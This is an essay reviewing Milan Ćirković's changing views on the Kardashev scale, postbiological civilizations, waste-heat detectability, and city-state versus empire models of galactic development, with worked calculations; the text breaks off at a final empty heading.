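# Milan Ćirković on the Kardashev scale and postbiological civilizations

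## What does the Kardashev scale measure?

Milan Ćirković is an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory in Belgrade who also writes on the philosophy of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 2006 he and Robert Bradbury argued in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that researchers should abandon or significantly modify the Kardashev scale. But in his 2015 review, *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, he defended the scale, though he proposed some repairs and listed exceptions.

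The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks technological civilizations by how much energy they use per second. In the usual summary, a Type 1 civilization commands the energy of its planet, a Type 2 civilization that of its star, and a Type 3 civilization that of its galaxy. This summary fits what Kardashev wrote about Types 2 and 3, but not what he wrote about Type 1.

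### Kardashev's radio problem

Kardashev wanted to know whether the radio telescopes of his day could detect a signal from another civilization, and how strong its transmitter would have to be. He considered a transmitter that broadcasts equally in all directions. Its signal spreads over a growing sphere, so the power that reaches an antenna of a given size falls with the square of the distance. Sending information faster also takes more power, because each bit has to stand out from the background noise.

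*A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) restates the result that sending 300,000 bits per second over about 3 million parsecs (roughly ten million light-years) takes about 4×10^26 watts, close to the total output of the Sun. Many galaxies lie within that distance. Even at this power, the transmission would be slow. Kardashev estimated that all human publications contain about 10^14 bits, which would take about ten years to send at that rate.

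No society confined to a planet's resources could run such a transmitter. Kardashev therefore sorted civilizations by the power available to them:

- Type 1, about 4×10^12 watts: a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth".
- Type 2, about 4×10^26 watts: a civilization that can harness the energy its own star radiates.
- Type 3, about 4×10^37 watts: a civilization with energy on the scale of its own galaxy.

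The steps between types are uneven. Type 2 uses a hundred trillion times the power of Type 1, and Type 3 uses a hundred billion times the power of Type 2. Kardashev did not think the higher types were absurdly remote, because steady growth compounds. He calculated that if power use grew 1% a year, humanity would reach Type 2 in about 3,200 years and Type 3 in about 5,800.

Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, points out that in the 1964 text Type 2 and 3 civilizations transmit, while Type 1 civilizations, including ours, listen. The power levels are upper limits on what a civilization could put into a signal, since nobody would expect it to spend all its energy on a beacon. Ćirković likewise describes the original scale as a practical guide to what a search might find, and says that later use has obscured this.

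### Sagan's version, and where humanity stands

In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973) the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed finer divisions. He set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17 watts, Type 1.2 at 10^18 watts, and so on, with each tenth of a type standing for a tenfold increase in power. This evened out Kardashev's steps, so that each whole type is ten billion times the one below it. Writers now usually express the scheme as an equation, with P for power and n for the type:

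n = 1 + (1/10) × log10(P / 10^16 W)

Ćirković uses a figure of 1.77×10^13 watts for human civilization in 2012. Dividing by 10^16 gives 0.00177, whose logarithm is about −2.75. A tenth of that is −0.275, and adding 1 gives 0.72 on the Kardashev scale. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the Sun's output of 3.8×10^26 watts.

A more recent figure gives a similar rating. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's total energy supply rose 1.7% in 2025 to more than 600 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10^18 joules). That averages about 1.9×10^13 watts over the year, or Type 0.73.

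| Power in watts | What it corresponds to | Sagan's number |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10^12 | Kardashev's Type 1 | 0.66 |
| 1.77×10^13 | Human use in 2012 | 0.72 |
| 1.9×10^13 | Human use in 2025 | 0.73 |
| 10^16 | Sagan's Type 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.74×10^17 | All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.12 |
| 3.8×10^26 | The Sun's total output | 2.06 |
| 4×10^37 | Kardashev's Type 3 | 3.16 |

Humanity is a Type 1 civilization by Kardashev's definition but not by Sagan's. We use nearly five times the power Kardashev gave for Type 1. Sagan's threshold is more than five hundred times our current power use, and at the 2025 growth rate we would need about 370 years to reach it.

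Much popular writing mixes the two. Nielsen traces how Sagan and later the physicist Michio Kaku turned Type 1 into a goal. Kaku describes a Type 1 civilization as one that uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet and may control its weather and earthquakes. None of this is in Kardashev's paper. The same confusion appears in the research literature. *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* defines the first class as possession of "all energy of its planet" and then gives Kardashev's figure of 4×10^12 watts, though the Earth receives about 40,000 times as much from sunlight alone. Ćirković quotes Kardashev's wording but uses the planetary reading, and his rating of humanity as Type 0.72 comes from Sagan's scale.

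Authors routinely credit the equation to Sagan's book, but the book contains only the first few steps and the remark that our civilization is something like Type 0.7. The equation does follow from those steps, but its earliest known appearance is in a Wikipedia article dated 27 November 2004, which cited Sagan as its source. Sagan also spoke of power used for interstellar communication, whereas people who use the equation put in a civilization's total power consumption. His own figure of 0.7 for the Earth only works with the total.

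Neither version of the scale should be taken too literally. Ćirković points out that most stars are fainter than the Sun. A civilization that captured all the light from a red dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's output would be Type 2 by Kardashev's description but about Type 1.76 by the equation. Ćirković treats the milestones as rough signs of what a civilization can do in its own surroundings. He also prefers Arabic numerals to Kardashev's Roman ones because they allow fractions and a Type 0.

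### Dyson spheres and waste heat

Kardashev's example of a Type 2 civilization was one that had built a Dyson sphere. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that catch most of the light. A single rigid shell would be unstable, so the usual solution is a swarm of separate collectors, numerous enough to catch nearly all the starlight.

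The energy does not disappear when the civilization uses it. Computers and motors turn what they consume into heat, and if the swarm kept that heat it would get hotter and hotter. Its temperature settles where it radiates as much power as it absorbs, apart from whatever its builders store or beam away. For a complete swarm at distance R from a star of luminosity L, radiating outward as a perfect emitter, the balance is

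L = 4πR² × σT⁴

where T is the temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. With the Sun's luminosity and the Earth's distance from the Sun, T comes to about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C. A body at that temperature radiates most strongly near 7 micrometres, in the infrared, while sunlight peaks near 0.5 micrometres, in the visible range. A swarm ten times farther out would be cooler, about 125 kelvin, and would radiate at longer wavelengths still. The total power leaving the system would be the same in both cases.

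From far away, a finished Dyson sphere would look as luminous as a star but give off almost no visible light. A galaxy full of them would be unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. A civilization gives off waste heat whether or not it wants to communicate. Kardashev first used his types to classify possible transmitters, but their power levels also indicate how much heat a silent civilization would give off, and so how easily astronomers could notice it.

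### The Fermi paradox

Astronomers have so far noticed nothing of the kind. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that old civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question in 1950.

This expectation is based largely on the ages of Earth-like planets. Ćirković cites calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver and colleagues that put their median age at 6.4 billion years, give or take 0.9 billion, compared with about 4.5 billion for the Earth. If intelligence takes roughly as long to appear elsewhere as it did here, civilizations on the older half of those planets would have had a head start of at least about 1.9 billion years.

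That is ample time to spread through a galaxy. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite estimates of 50 million to one billion years for exploring the galactic disc at speeds well below that of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, a traveller could cross the Galaxy in a million years, and could have done so 4,500 times since the Earth formed. A single expanding civilization would be enough to fill the Galaxy, and it would spread faster with self-replicating probes.

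The size of the head start is less certain than the median suggests. Vidal and colleagues report one result that 75% of stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, and another that only about 53% of nearby Sun-like stars are, which would make the Sun close to average. The lower figure weakens the argument only a little, because the argument needs only a few civilizations that are much older than ours. It depends more on the assumption about biology, since a great many old planets could have no civilizations if intelligence hardly ever evolves.

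Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from arguments like these that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues reject the inference because people have barely begun to look for probes or traces of past visits. That is a fair reply about probes, which could be small and easy to miss, but it is weaker against the form of the paradox that Ćirković draws from the Kardashev scale. He argues that somebody has had enough time to build a Type 3 civilization in the Milky Way, and there plainly isn't one. A society that drew on most of the Galaxy's starlight would have changed the Galaxy's appearance, but the Milky Way looks like a large spiral galaxy and forms stars at the rate astronomers expect of one. This is much stronger evidence against enormous power use than against intelligence as such, and Ćirković allows that smaller civilizations, somewhere between Type 2 and Type 3, may have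 existed here.

### The postbiological universe

Greater intelligence may not mean greater power use if very old civilizations are unlike ours. The historian of science Steven Dick (2003) explored that possibility in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, arguing that machines may be the predominant intelligence in the universe. A postbiological civilization is one whose members are machines, uploaded minds or other entities no longer shaped mainly by biological evolution.

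Dick starts with the oldest Sun-like stars, which formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, it first appeared some 7.5 billion years ago. He then considers how long a technological civilization lasts, which is mostly guesswork because our only example has had radio for about a century. Dick thinks a nuclear war would probably leave survivors with enough technology to rebuild, and that a civilization able to live in space could survive asteroid impacts that might otherwise end it. Finally, he argues that culture changes far faster than biology. A species like ours evolves little over a few thousand years, but its technology may become unrecognizable in that time.

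Dick proposes the Intelligence Principle to predict where the change leads. It holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He argues on Darwinian grounds that intelligence helped *Homo sapiens* displace other hominids, and that a society that declined to increase its intelligence would risk losing out to competitors that did, including machines. Because brains have structural limits, he expects intelligence to improve mainly through artificial intelligence.

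Dick roughly estimates that a technological civilization is biological for its first century, may be a mixture of organisms and machines between 100 and 1,000 years, and has almost certainly become postbiological after 1,000 years. If the biological phase lasts about a thousand years and civilizations survive for a billion, only one in a million is biological at any given time.

The one-in-a-million estimate depends heavily on the assumption that civilizations last a billion years. If they typically lasted 10,000 years, about a tenth would still be biological. Machines would remain the majority, but if nearly all civilizations died within their first few centuries, there would be no postbiological universe. The Intelligence Principle is also open to doubt. Dick concedes that social scientists have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, so he is extrapolating from trends on one planet.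 He also mentions the philosophical dispute over whether machines can match human intelligence, and Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. He answers that such restraints may weaken over the very long run. This is plausible for some societies, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it for all of them.

Dick expects postbiological intelligences to be more interested in receiving signals from creatures like us than in sending them, so the powerful signals Kardashev had in mind in 1964 may never have been sent. Astronomers could still find these civilizations by their waste heat if they use a great deal of power, but the Intelligence Principle does not settle whether they would. A civilization can increase its intelligence by taking in more energy, which moves it up the Kardashev scale, or it can stay where it is on the scale and get more computation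 out of the energy it already has.

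## Why did Ćirković first reject the scale?

In 2006 Ćirković and Bradbury expected advanced civilizations to favor efficiency. They accepted Dick's Intelligence Principle and concluded that the need to process information would shape very old societies more than any desire for power, so ranking those societies by power would miss what matters most about them. Bradbury had already proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a computer made of nested shells around a star, and they thought it made little difference whether an advanced civilization has computers or is one. Either way, the physics of heat limits what it can do.

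### The cost of a bit

A computer can do more with each unit of energy when it is colder. Ćirković and Bradbury express this with a bound that goes back to the physicists Léon Brillouin and Rolf Landauer:

I_max = E / (kT ln 2)

I_max is the largest number of bits a computer can process with energy E, T is the computer's temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-16 erg per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.

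At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9×10^-14 erg, so one erg is enough for about 3.5×10^13 bits. The coldest natural surroundings are those of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, one erg is enough for about 3.8×10^15 bits, roughly 110 times as many.

Erasing information is the step in computing that requires a minimum amount of energy. Resetting a bit to zero turns two possible states into one, which lowers the computer's entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they take in at least kT ln 2 of heat. An operation that keeps enough information to run backwards has no such minimum, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle carry out any calculation using only such operations.

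Ćirković and Bradbury say the bound holds for classical computation. That is too broad, because the bound covers only irreversible operations, and a classical computer can be reversible. They mention quantum computers as a possible exception and leave the energy needed to erase bits to a fuller treatment. Cold would still help a reversible computer, which has to erase bits whenever it corrects an error or clears its memory for new data. But the factor of 110 would apply only to the energy it uses for erasing.

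### Outward through the Galaxy

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested at a conference in 1971 that advanced computers would shed their heat into the microwave background. Ćirković and Bradbury think a machine inside a galaxy cannot cool quite to the temperature of that background, because starlight warms it. Near the Sun, starlight gives a dust grain about a million times as much energy as collisions with interstellar gas do. Starlight weakens towards the edge of the Galaxy, so a large solid body should be colder there.

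Beyond about 20 kiloparsecs from the centre (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years, and the Sun lies at about 8 kiloparsecs), nearly all the Galaxy's light comes from farther in. They therefore treat the Galaxy as a single point of light. The starlight that reaches a body at distance R falls as 1/R², while the heat the body radiates rises as T⁴. When the two balance,

T⁴ ∝ 1/R², so T ∝ 1/√R

Computation per unit of energy is proportional to 1/T, so it rises as √R. A computer four times as far out would be at half the temperature and could do twice as much computation per erg. This scaling holds until the computer's temperature approaches that of the microwave background.

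This leads to their "migration hypothesis", that advanced civilizations will tend to move their computing towards the cold rim, where Ćirković and Bradbury place a "Galactic technological zone". The travellers would be compact and could cross space slowly as stored information, using energy almost entirely to speed up and slow down. Ćirković and Bradbury expect better efficiency to make up for this energy use quickly, perhaps in less time than the journey takes, though they give no worked example. The supply of matter limits how far out civilizations could move, since ordinary matter thins out exponentially with distance.

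The thermodynamic gain from crossing the Galaxy is smaller than the scaling law suggests, because most of the benefit comes from leaving the home star. Ćirković and Bradbury put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7×10^-13 erg per cubic centimetre and that of the microwave background at 4×10^-13. A perfectly black object exposed to both, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 kelvin. At the rim, 20 kiloparsecs out, it would settle at about 2.9 kelvin, given the luminosity they use for the Galaxy. Moving a computer from room temperature to the space between the nearest stars would raise its efficiency about 86-fold, and moving it on to the rim would add only another fifth.

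They have other reasons for the longer journey. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts threaten the inner Galaxy more than the outskirts. The gas farther out also contains more of the original hydrogen and less of the heavy elements, which decline by about 15% per kiloparsec. Stars turn only about 1% of their mass into energy and scatter most of that energy into space, so a careful civilization might prefer to collect unburnt hydrogen and control the fusion itself.

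A computer must also get rid of the heat it produces. To stay at 10 kelvin, a machine running on the Sun's whole output would need a radiating surface about 1,550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, according to the same energy balance that sets the temperature of a Dyson sphere. Very cold computing therefore suits a civilization of modest power much better than one high on the Kardashev scale.

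### The most controversial assumption

Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions behind their argument. Several are ordinary working rules of science, for instance that the laws of physics hold everywhere and that the Earth is not special. Another is that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system will remain difficult and expensive for everyone, at all times. This assumption nearly rules out Type 3 civilizations from the start.

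Their eighth assumption, which they call the "most controversial," is that advanced civilizations will tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, regardless of differences in biology and culture. They defend it by imagining two long-term strategies. A civilization might devote itself to pleasure, which they compare to the Roman Empire, or to the greatest achievements possible, which they compare to the Greek Olympics. They say that in either case it would want as much computational capacity and efficiency as it could get.

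But the most efficient society may not be the one that computes the most. Total computation is the energy supply multiplied by the amount of computation each unit of energy allows. With the same energy supply, cooling a computer from 300 kelvin to the temperature of the microwave background raises the maximum about 110 times. Replacing humanity's present energy supply with the Sun's whole output would raise it about 2×10^13 times at the same temperature. A society that wanted the most computation would therefore have good reason to reach Type 2, and perhaps to go beyond it. The defence works only for a society that cares more about avoiding waste than about how much it computes, or one that cannot get more energy with reasonable effort.

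### City-states and empires

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, turned this preference for efficiency into a general model of how civilizations develop. He wrote that the Kardashev scale is "of very limited value in the real SETI effort" and partly misleading. Yet he also used the scale to define an advanced technological civilization, which in his sense has already reached Type 2. He mainly objected to the idea that such a civilization would go on to Type 3.

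In the *empire-state model*, a civilization spreads from star to star, takes in new resources and increases its population for as long as it can. It treats limits to growth as obstacles to overcome. Ćirković identifies this model with Type 3 civilizations and those on their way to becoming Type 3.

In the *city-state model*, the limits are hard, and the civilization willingly imposes some of them on itself. It uses the resources of its own planetary system and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, which it may mine for resources to bring home rather than settle. It concentrates on doing everything better, especially computation. Growing beyond a certain size would make it less efficient, because signals would take longer to arrive, carry less information and pick up more noise. Light crosses a planetary system in hours but takes years to reach the next star. Ćirković calls both models oversimplified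 extremes and expects real civilizations to mix them.

The city-state model is a rival account of where development leads, but neither this essay nor the 2006 paper replaces Kardashev's numbers. Ćirković gives no unit of optimization and no thresholds, so nobody could use the model to rank two civilizations.

Ćirković's city-state is also less opposed to Kardashev than it looks. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019) describes Kardashev's "urbanisation" hypothesis that civilizations should gather into compact systems and concentrate their resources in a few objects. Kardashev combined this with power levels up to Type 3, but the Soviet researcher V. S. Troitsky held that physical and ecological limits would keep a civilization's power down. The city-state is compact like Kardashev's civilizations and accepts limits like those Troitsky described.

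### Cost, ethics, politics and history

Ćirković doubts that interstellar expansion will ever be cheap, unless physics permits shortcuts such as wormholes. He points to European colonialism, where he thinks the costs of empire generally exceeded the benefits, most clearly for Spain and Portugal. War with rivals or with the inhabitants of distant systems would add to the costs. The argument is plausible for fleets of settlers. But when he and Bradbury called interstellar travel expensive in 2006, they made an exception for nanomachines, and the fastest scenarios for filling a galaxy rely on small self-replicating probes.

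He also considers a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competing colonists strip resources at a moving frontier and leave exhausted space behind. Ćirković thinks the prospect is so bad that civilizations would see it coming and choose another path early. This underestimates the problem, because people overuse a commons when each gains by taking resources before the others do, and they may continue even when everyone can see where it leads.

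Ćirković's ethical objection is that colonists would contaminate or replace the life they found. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa, and widespread settlement would do far more damage than one probe. He argues that only the need to survive could justify such settlement, and that a city-state has no such need. The argument is weak for lifeless planetary systems, and it assumes that other civilizations share this moral concern.

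The political argument concerns tyranny. Natural disasters could no longer destroy an advanced civilization, so its dangers would be largely internal. Ćirković considers totalitarian rule one of the most lasting of these. A state that maintains huge forces for conquest can turn them on its own citizens. He claims only a weak advantage for the city-state here, since a compact society can become totalitarian too.

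Ćirković considers the argument from history the weakest. He counts no more than two dozen empires, from Assyria to the United States, against countless city-states in Greece, medieval Italy, the Andes and elsewhere. But counting Athens and Rome as one example each leaves out how much land and how many people the empires absorbed. An astronomer looking for civilizations would be more likely to notice the ones that absorbed others.

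### Why a postbiological society might stay at home

Ćirković gives most weight to motives. He noticed an inconsistency among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limitations. They usually explain human drives by natural selection, yet they expect our postbiological descendants to pursue the same aims with better tools.

Ćirković argues that species spread into every available niche because natural selection rewarded those that did, not because spreading is a basic property of life or intelligence. The same explanation covers the desire for many children, the protection of kin and competition for territory. He then imagines a society of uploaded minds like the one in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Its members have no genes to pass on, no breeding population to maintain and no rivals for food, and they can copy themselves whenever they like. If selection created the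 urge to expand but no longer governs such a society, most or all of the motive for building an empire should disappear.

Ćirković also argues against other motives that might take its place. He expects molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, to use resources so efficiently that nobody would need an empire for economic reasons. He thinks religious zeal and feelings of moral superiority are unlikely to drive advanced societies. Curiosity does not require settlement, since a city-state could watch the Galaxy with large telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad.

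A civilization need not leave even when its star dies. Nuclear fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as energy, and Ćirković points out that the gravity of a remnant such as a neutron star or black hole offers at least ten times as much. He also suggests that if success means being able to shape one's surroundings at will, a civilization has reason to turn inward, because a digital world is far easier to reshape than a physical one.

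### Would the urge to expand really lapse?

The end of natural selection would remove the original cause of expansionism, but the motive could persist for a long time. Similarly, people still crave sugar and fat even where food is plentiful. Uploaded human minds would begin with human desires and edit them only if they wanted to, and machines might inherit the aims of their biological designers.

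A civilization may expand without an evolved urge to do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that intelligent agents will tend to seek resources whatever their final goals, because matter and energy help with almost anything. A society that cares only about proving theorems could prove more of them with a second star. This objection is especially awkward for Ćirković because his optimizers want computation, and more energy allows more computation at any level of efficiency.

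Ćirković could reply that distant resources are worth less than nearby ones. A civilization that thinks as a single mind gains little from a computer whose answers arrive years later, and one that aims at a perfection it can reach may not need a second star. The delay is a good reason not to scatter computers, but a weaker one against fetching fuel, which he allows his city-states to do. A civilization with a finite goal could also still want reserves against accidents or hostile neighbours.

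A civilization could also behave like a city-state in its daily life, with its computing concentrated at home, and still expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes this point against theories that expect advanced societies to turn inward. Probes, archives and "seed systems" around nearby stars would protect a society against local disaster and would take little energy or effort.

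Selection may also continue after biology ends, because it needs only things that copy themselves, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Hanson's model of the stripped frontier treats colonization as an evolutionary contest in which the colonists who spread fastest come to dominate the frontier. Suppose one machine in a million keeps copying itself, so that its line doubles every 10,000 years, while the number of other machines stays constant. After 20 doublings, or 200,000 years, its line would be as numerous as the rest combined. Ćirković emphasizes how easily digital minds could copy themselves, but that ability makes this sort of takeover easier.

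Ćirković (2009) gives one answer in a later review, *Fermi's Paradox*. He denies that all complex living systems must evolve by natural selection, and mentions Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, as one alternative. He and Bradbury had likewise expected postbiological change to be deliberate. This is only a partial answer, because even if new variants are designed deliberately, any that copy themselves faster than others will still become more common.

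He would do better to argue that a civilization could prevent the contest from starting by checking every copy for errors and forbidding unlimited copying, which fits the self-imposed limits of the city-state model. But it would have to control every probe and breakaway group for millions of years. Ćirković also cites researcher Bob Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. But containment means acting across interstellar distances, and in 2006 he and Bradbury doubted that policing the Galaxy would be worthwhile even as a protection against supernovae. Their theory therefore depends on nearly every civilization choosing restraint and keeping to it. Ćirković concedes in the 2009 review that its success depends on how universal the drive to optimize resources is.

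His later writing does not make clear whether he still believes that the motives for expansion disappear. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), he warns that sceptical arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018) describes a different future, in which the products of an advanced culture become indistinguishable from its natural environment.

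In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) reviewed two books critical of transhumanism and defended the settlement of Mars. He also quoted with approval Hanson's claim that future AIs will be our descendants, and that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants even when they are very different. This seems hard to reconcile with the view that selection loses its importance once biology does. But Ćirković uses the passage to answer fears that AI will exterminate us, and a settlement on Mars fits the city-state model because it would still lie within the home system. He does not mention the Kardashev scale or either of his two models in the essay, so it does not show his current view of them.

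## What does the 2015 paper conclude?

Ćirković concluded in 2015 that the Kardashev scale "remains the best taxonomical tool" for SETI and for thinking about humanity's future. His main reason is that power use, though it may be a crude measure of progress, gives a rough idea of how easily astronomers could notice a civilization. In 2008 he had said the scale was of very limited value to real searches.

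He does not explain the change. In the 2015 paper, he does not cite *Against the Empire*. He cites the 2006 paper with Bradbury only for the idea that a civilization might settle on optimization as its lasting aim, and does not mention its proposal to abandon or significantly modify the scale. He could say that he chose to modify the scale, though he describes his changes as rather conservative.

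Developments in between may explain this. In 2011 Bradbury, Ćirković and George Dvorsky proposed "Dysonian SETI", which looks for artefacts and other traces of technology as well as messages. In 2014 and 2015 astronomers published a large infrared search for civilizations in other galaxies. Astronomers could use Kardashev's types to estimate how much waste heat to expect in such searches.

Ćirković also separates classifying civilizations from explaining them. He cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's remark that Darwin would not have been possible without Linnaeus. Linnaeus's classification of species proved useful even though he was wrong about their origin. Similarly, someone could believe that most civilizations stay small and still use Kardashev's types to describe what a search might find. This would reconcile the scale with Ćirković's earlier theory of why civilizations stay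 at home, but not with his 2008 verdict, which was about practical searches.

Ćirković goes beyond classification by suggesting that the types are "attractors", states towards which civilizations tend to develop. He leaves why they would do so for a future theory to explain. His 2008 essay gave several reasons to doubt that they tend towards Type 3.

### Why a few large civilizations may be easier to find

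SETI researchers have often concentrated on N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy. The Drake equation estimates N by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the lifetime of civilizations. Ćirković considers N largely a distraction. He argues that one Type 3 civilization is a better target than a hundred, a thousand or perhaps a million civilizations at our level, because its traces would be easier to detect and recognize as artificial.

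If a million civilizations like ours were scattered through the disc of the Milky Way, the nearest would probably be about a hundred light-years away. We would receive more than a hundred trillion times as much waste heat from a single Type 3 civilization in a galaxy ten million light-years away than from that neighbor. The comparison is less one-sided for deliberate signals, since a nearby civilization of modest power could aim a radio beam at us.

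Ćirković makes the point more general by proposing that detectability is *superadditive*:

d(m + n) ≥ d(m) + d(n)

Here d(m) is the average detectability of a civilization that manages resources m. A civilization with five planetary systems should be at least as detectable as five civilizations with one system each, or as two civilizations with three systems and two. It should usually be more detectable, because astronomers could also detect its transport and communications between systems.

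This is plausible, but Ćirković does not demonstrate it, and he admits that nobody has a clear general measure of detectability. If d stands for waste heat, the two sides are equal when each system uses the same power. Any surplus has to come from traffic and messages, and the civilization might send the messages in narrow laser beams that miss us. The variable d can't be the probability of detection either, because five civilizations with a 30% chance each would add up to 150%. The formula also leaves out the chance that one of the separate civilizations may be near us, and so easier to detect.

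Ćirković does not claim that complexity is also superadditive. Small structures can be more complex than large ones, so a bigger civilization may be easier to detect without being more advanced. This is consistent with his earlier objection to ranking civilizations by power.

### Just above Type 2

A Type 3 civilization in the Milky Way would be the easiest target, but astronomers can already rule it out. Civilizations below Type 1 could exist in large numbers, even around the nearest stars, but they are very hard to see. Ćirković infers that the best targets lie in between. He conjectures that they are Type 2.x civilizations, which manage several planetary systems but not a whole galaxy, and that they are probably towards the lower end of that range.

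The best target in this trade-off depends on how quickly civilizations become rarer as their power rises. A Type 2.1 civilization has ten times the power of a Type 2.0. A telescope that detects waste heat above a certain brightness can see it about 3.2 times as far away, and so can search about 32 times the volume. Looking for Type 2.1 civilizations instead of Type 2.0 is worthwhile if they are more than one thirty-second as common. Over distances much larger than the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, the search covers an area more than a volume, so they would have to be more than a tenth as common. Nobody knows the proportion, and Ćirković does not estimate it.

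He later found another argument for rare but conspicuous targets. Centauri Dreams' *Technosignatures and the Age of Civilizations* (2021) describes a study in which he and the astronomer Amedeo Balbi sorted technosignatures, the observable traces of technology, by whether they last about a thousand, a million or a billion years. The share of all such traces that still exist at a given time is roughly their duration divided by the Galaxy's age. If the Galaxy is ten billion years old, that share is one in ten million for traces that last a thousand years and one in ten for those that last a billion, so a billion-year trace is about a million times as likely to still exist as a thousand-year one.

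Balbi and Ćirković recommended searching for megastructures, interstellar probes, persistent beacons and the activities of civilizations above Type 2. They also point out that our Voyager probes could outlast us by millions of years or more, so a long-lasting trace need not come from a powerful civilization. Their argument favours the Type 2.x range only if powerful civilizations leave more durable traces than weak ones do, or many more of them.

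Ćirković also adds a Type 4 civilization, which manages the resources of the observable universe, and a Type 5 civilization, which manages those of a multiverse. These additions complete the sequence but are of little use in searching for civilizations, and in his table he wonders whether detectability still matters beyond Type 4. He rates humanity at about 0.8 in the same table, although his equation gives 0.72.

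### Introdus and the Krell Machine

Ćirković uses the term *defeater scenario* for a case in which the scale would mislead a search. He takes two from fiction, arguing that novels and films give details that a bare thought experiment would leave vague.

He bases the first, *Introdus*, on Egan's *Diaspora*. A civilization's members have uploaded themselves into virtual worlds that run on tiny, extremely efficient hardware. They know how to rebuild planetary systems but have no wish to, and they may even think it wrong to interfere with their surroundings. Ćirković suggests their hardware could be so efficient that its waste heat would not stand out from the natural background.

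To stay hidden, they would have to use little power as well as be efficient, because the power they use still ends up as heat. This is quite possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a trillion uploaded minds that each used the same amount would need 2×10^13 watts. That is roughly what humanity uses today, and it would rank them at about Type 0.73. The rating would be correct for their power use, but would mislead someone who took it as a measure of what a civilization knows or could do.

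The other scenario, the *Krell Machine*, comes from the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956). In the film, a people called the Krell built an underground machine with a volume of about 33,000 cubic kilometres that could turn thoughts into physical reality. Ćirković places its power somewhere between Type 1 and Type 2. The Krell vanished 200,000 years before humans arrived, and no trace of them remained above ground.

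Such a machine would be harder to hide than the film suggests. If it ran continuously at Type 1.0 inside a planet like the Earth, its heat would warm the surface by only about 5 kelvin. At Type 1.5 the surface would reach about 2,400 kelvin, as hot as the coolest stars. If the machine used the Sun's whole output, the surface would reach about 60,000 kelvin. The Krell could therefore conceal great power only if they seldom used it or could shed the heat in a form we cannot detect. Ćirković says that a stealthy Type 3 civilization would be extremely contrived, and hiding the heat becomes a problem well below Type 2.

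Ćirković thinks both kinds of civilization would be hard to detect and easy to misclassify. An astronomer who found one of the Introdus computers might take it for a small probe from a society no more capable than ours. Someone who saw the Krell's planet from a distance while the machine was idle might conclude that nobody had ever lived there.

### Is Introdus the city-state again?

Ćirković regards departures from the scale as "too rare, bizarre, and seemingly of small practical import" to overturn it, though he wants researchers to study them with numerical models. He is also struck by how few such departures scientists and novelists have imagined. But the number of imagined scenarios is weak evidence of how common they are in the Galaxy, because a single scenario could describe nearly every old civilization.

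In the 2015 paper, Ćirković writes that Introdus belongs to a wider class of cases in which a society makes optimization its lasting goal, and he cites his 2006 paper with Bradbury as the source. In that paper, they expected advanced civilizations in general to pursue optimization. He now treats it as an exception, but gives no new evidence that it is rare.

Introdus is also very similar to Ćirković's 2008 city-state. He illustrated both with Egan's uploaded minds, and in both the inhabitants live compactly and have lost the motive to expand. The main difference is that the city-state has already reached Type 2, by his 2008 definition of an advanced civilization, while the inhabitants of Introdus need almost no outside resources. Introdus is therefore best understood as an extreme city-state that uses very little power.

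An ordinary city-state civilization fits on the Kardashev scale. It would be Type 2 if it used most of its star's light, and slightly above Type 2 if it also mined a few neighbouring systems. In 2015, Ćirković expected to find the best search targets in that range. His earlier and 2015 positions are more compatible than his verdicts on the scale suggest, although by then he also wanted searches to give higher priority to signs of interstellar colonization, which he had earlier argued was unlikely.

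### Kecskes, Galántai and Barrow

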